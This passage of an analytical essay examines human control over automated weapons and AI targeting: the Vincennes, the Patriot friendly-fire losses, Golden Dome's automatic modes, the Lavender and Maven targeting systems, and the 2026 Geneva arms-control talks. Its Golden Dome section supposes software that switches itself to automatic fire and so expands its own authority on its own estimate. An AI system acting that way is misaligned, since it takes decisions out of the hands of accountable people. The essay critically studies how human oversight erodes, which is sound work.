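A person approved this attack by name, so it looks like the strictest form of control. It still failed the tracking condition, because the most important fact, that the plane was climbing away from a normal take-off, was in the computer but didn't affect the outcome. A rule that made the system compare the crew's reports with its own altitude record might have saved the airliner, which supports putting some of the reasoning into the machine beforehand.

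But lack of time doesn't fully explain the mistake. David Carlson, the captain of a nearby American frigate, later wrote that he had watched the same aircraft and decided it was no threat. The crew of the Vincennes had also helped to create their own emergency, as the railway company did when it waited until the tomatoes were rotting. They had pursued the gunboats into Iranian waters, and the fight left them less attention for the aircraft.

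### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at aircraft and other missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both airmen. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

In the Tornado's case, the computer classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the crew believed it was heading for them. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. The Tornado didn't answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because the plane's equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew less about the air traffic around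 them.

The board found that the crew were fully trained, but that their training was mostly in recognising threats in general and gave them little practice at spotting false alarms. It also concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The operators made the final decision, but they had little basis for rejecting the computer's classification.

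In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, describes a different failure in the F/A-18 case. A false missile track appeared on the screens, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, though nobody had meant to order it to shoot.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach poorly suited to conditions in Iraq. The batteries had been designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq they faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, about four of its 13 alarms would be false. Rules that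 made sense under heavy missile attack led to the deaths of friendly airmen. The board recommended giving operators more control.

These cases support opposite conclusions about whether a person or a machine should decide, but in each, operators with a minute or two to act accepted the first explanation that fitted their expectations. A veto can't correct that unless the operators have a quick, independent way to check the explanation, such as a second radar or a reliable identification signal.

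### Golden Dome and the switch to automatic

Golden Dome is President Trump's plan for a missile shield over the United States, with some of its interceptors in orbit. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has described a gradual approach in which people are fully involved at the start and automation increases as a threat accelerates. A speaker at a Reagan Foundation panel told Guetlein that the job was to give the president "more time and more options". But Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argues that defence against massed or hypersonic missiles needs command systems that decide without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

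Both could be right about different parts of the same attack. An interceptor in orbit is meant to hit a long-range missile while the missile's engines are still burning, which they do for roughly three to five minutes. Suppose the burn lasts 180 seconds, sensors need 45 seconds to confirm and track the missile, and the interceptor needs 120 seconds to reach it. That leaves 15 seconds for a decision. If the interceptor misses, the warhead coasts through space for perhaps 20 minutes, so a person could sensibly decide whether to fire the next interceptor.

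Unfortunately, the automatic stage comes when the system has the least information. Early in the burn, it may be hard to tell where a missile is going, or whether the rocket is carrying a satellite. During the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon's technology chief made a fair argument that shooting at a missile in space puts few people at risk. That argument is weaker if the object might be another country's crewed spacecraft.

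Under Guetlein's approach, someone or something must also decide when to reduce human involvement. If an officer decides during the attack, that officer has one more decision to make before a deadline and may misunderstand its consequences, as happened with the F/A-18. If the software reduces human involvement whenever it calculates that time is short, it expands its own authority based on its own estimate. An enemy could exploit either arrangement by launching cheap decoys in quick succession to push the system into automatic mode and use up its interceptors.

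The remaining option is a standing instruction that sets the conditions beforehand. A named official could approve automatic fire only against objects that match certain flight paths, only after an agreed warning, and only until the attack ends, after which a person would again have to approve fire. That official would make the decision, perhaps months before the launch. This seems the best of the three options, because the official has time to think and investigators would know whom to question. However, it depends on people being able to reconstruct what happened. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* warns that military software, following rules written months earlier, already makes decisions in milliseconds, before any accountable person can work out what it did.

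Directive 3000.09's exemption for defenses against fast attacks may not cover Golden Dome. The exemption applies to "local defense" of bases and crewed vehicles, and a shield over a continent is hard to describe as local. Under the 2023 wording, an automatic mode for Golden Dome would probably need the full senior review.

### When a person formally decides

Most military AI searches images and intercepted messages, suggests targets and leaves a person to decide whether to fire. Amoroso and colleagues argue that these decision-support systems can undermine human control just as badly as weapons that fire on their own, and they call this the "extended" problem of meaningful human control. The person has the authority to reject a suggested target but works under conditions that make this unlikely.

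Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two ways in which time runs short. In nuclear early warning, the shortage is inherent because a missile may land less than 30 minutes after launch. Some experts hope that AI will detect a launch sooner and give leaders longer to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that even a very accurate system might make a rare and catastrophic mistake, so people would have to verify its warnings. Its reasoning may also be opaque, which would slow verification. If AI cut detection from four minutes to one but needed five extra minutes of checking, leaders would lose two minutes. Officers already check warnings from older sensors, so this objection applies only where AI adds more checking time than it saves in detection.

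In other cases, the military creates the shortage of time itself. Amoroso and colleagues base this on reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which quote anonymous officers. One officer said that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Another reported spending about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was a man. Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, according to the reports. Officers also said that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

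The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify people as militants and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice broke the legal duty to take precautions in attack. That conclusion would follow if the officers' accounts are accurate and typical, which outsiders can't easily check.

Nothing about the targets themselves limited each review to 20 seconds. Commanders could have allowed more time by adding staff or approving fewer strikes, neither of which would help a sailor with a missile 17 seconds away. The magazines reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review them all in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the work would take about 6,170 hours, or roughly 39 eight-hour days for a team of 20.

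Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite signs that it is wrong, makes the problem worse. Amoroso and colleagues add that reviewers have a list of targets in front of them but may have to search for evidence against a target, and people under pressure tend to treat what they can't see as if it didn't exist. Officers also have a career incentive to defer to the machine, because they can blame it if they follow a bad recommendation but get the blame themselves if they wrongly overrule it. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, describes how officers can drift from making decisions to supervising them while keeping formal authority.

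Amoroso and colleagues propose designs that slow people down at high-stakes decisions, a clear allocation of responsibility, and training that teaches scepticism about the software. Slowing down helps only when the hurry is artificial, so in missile defence, where the deadline is real, their proposals would have to take effect mostly before the attack. There is also a regulatory gap, because Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems and software that only recommends targets may not count as one. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from detecting a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would help close the gap.

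### A thousand targets in a day

The United States relied heavily on decision support in the war on Iran that it and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven, a targeting system built by the software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

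A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average, but that rate doesn't show how long or how carefully anyone checked each target. If 100 teams worked in parallel, each would have had about two hours and 24 minutes per target, and planners may have chosen and reviewed many targets months before the war. Some targets may also have had only a few seconds of attention. To judge how carefully people checked the targets, an investigator would need the time between each recommendation and its approval, the number of recommendations people rejected, and a record of what they looked at.

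One of the strikes hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Amodei said that a person makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*.

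The public evidence doesn't establish what caused the strike. If outdated intelligence was the cause, the error could have entered the database long before anyone was in a hurry, and a careful officer who read the file for an hour might have approved the same target. More time would have helped only if the officer used it to check something outside the file, such as a recent photograph. Amodei may well be right that a person makes the final decision, but his remark doesn't show whether that person had the means to discover the mistake.

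### Who wants which rules

Campaigners want a treaty on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups, told delegates in March that nobody can bear meaningful responsibility for a weapon without meaningful human control over it. Human Rights Watch wants to ban weapons that operate without such control or that target people, and to regulate the rest. The Red Cross takes a similar approach without using the phrase "meaningful human control". It would prohibit autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the others to certain targets, places and periods, which would still allow the Phalanx gun.

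The United States argues that existing law already covers these weapons. In a working paper of 4 November, it proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding document (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Governments could update such a document faster than a treaty. The United States also claims in the paper that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians. Some American leaders think the country may have to build these weapons if its competitors do (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

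The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller is sceptical for a different reason. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who reasons calmly and feels compassion. Real soldiers are frightened, tired and biased, and they often break the law, so a machine might obey it better. The Vincennes is good evidence that real soldiers fall short of this ideal. Rogers's crew mistook a climbing airliner for a diving fighter, even though the ship's computer correctly showed it climbing.

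The Patriot cases are a warning about the second part, because in them the machine made the original mistake. Heller's comparison is also fairest when a machine would replace a hurried person. It applies less well to a person with an hour to think, or to machines and people who check each other. Even a machine that made fewer errors would not meet the tracing condition if nobody understood it well enough to answer for its mistakes.

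### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. By August, Stop Killer Robots had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from a text by the convention's expert group.

The group's draft of December 2025, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text*, avoided the campaigners' phrase and referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece said in the later talks that it preferred the original wording of one paragraph but could accept "control and human judgment", because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

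The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations on rules that could prevent machines from killing without human control or accountability, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account from an advocacy group that favours a treaty, reports that a clear majority initially backed a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m. on the final Saturday, the text still included an offer to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

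The 128 parties therefore agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, but they haven't settled what legal force it will have. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that the conference president, Julien Thoni, said the work should establish which weapons the law of war forbids and which it only regulates. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Løvold thinks that states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on landmines did in the 1990s. The landmine treaty changed the way many armies fight, but the United States and Russia never joined it.

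Even a binding agreement might not require anyone to be present when a weapon fires. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said in September that it didn't read the expert group's references to control and judgment as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a commander could comply by setting limits beforehand. The negotiators would still have to decide how long those limits may last and how much the commander must understand about the weapon before leaving it to fire.
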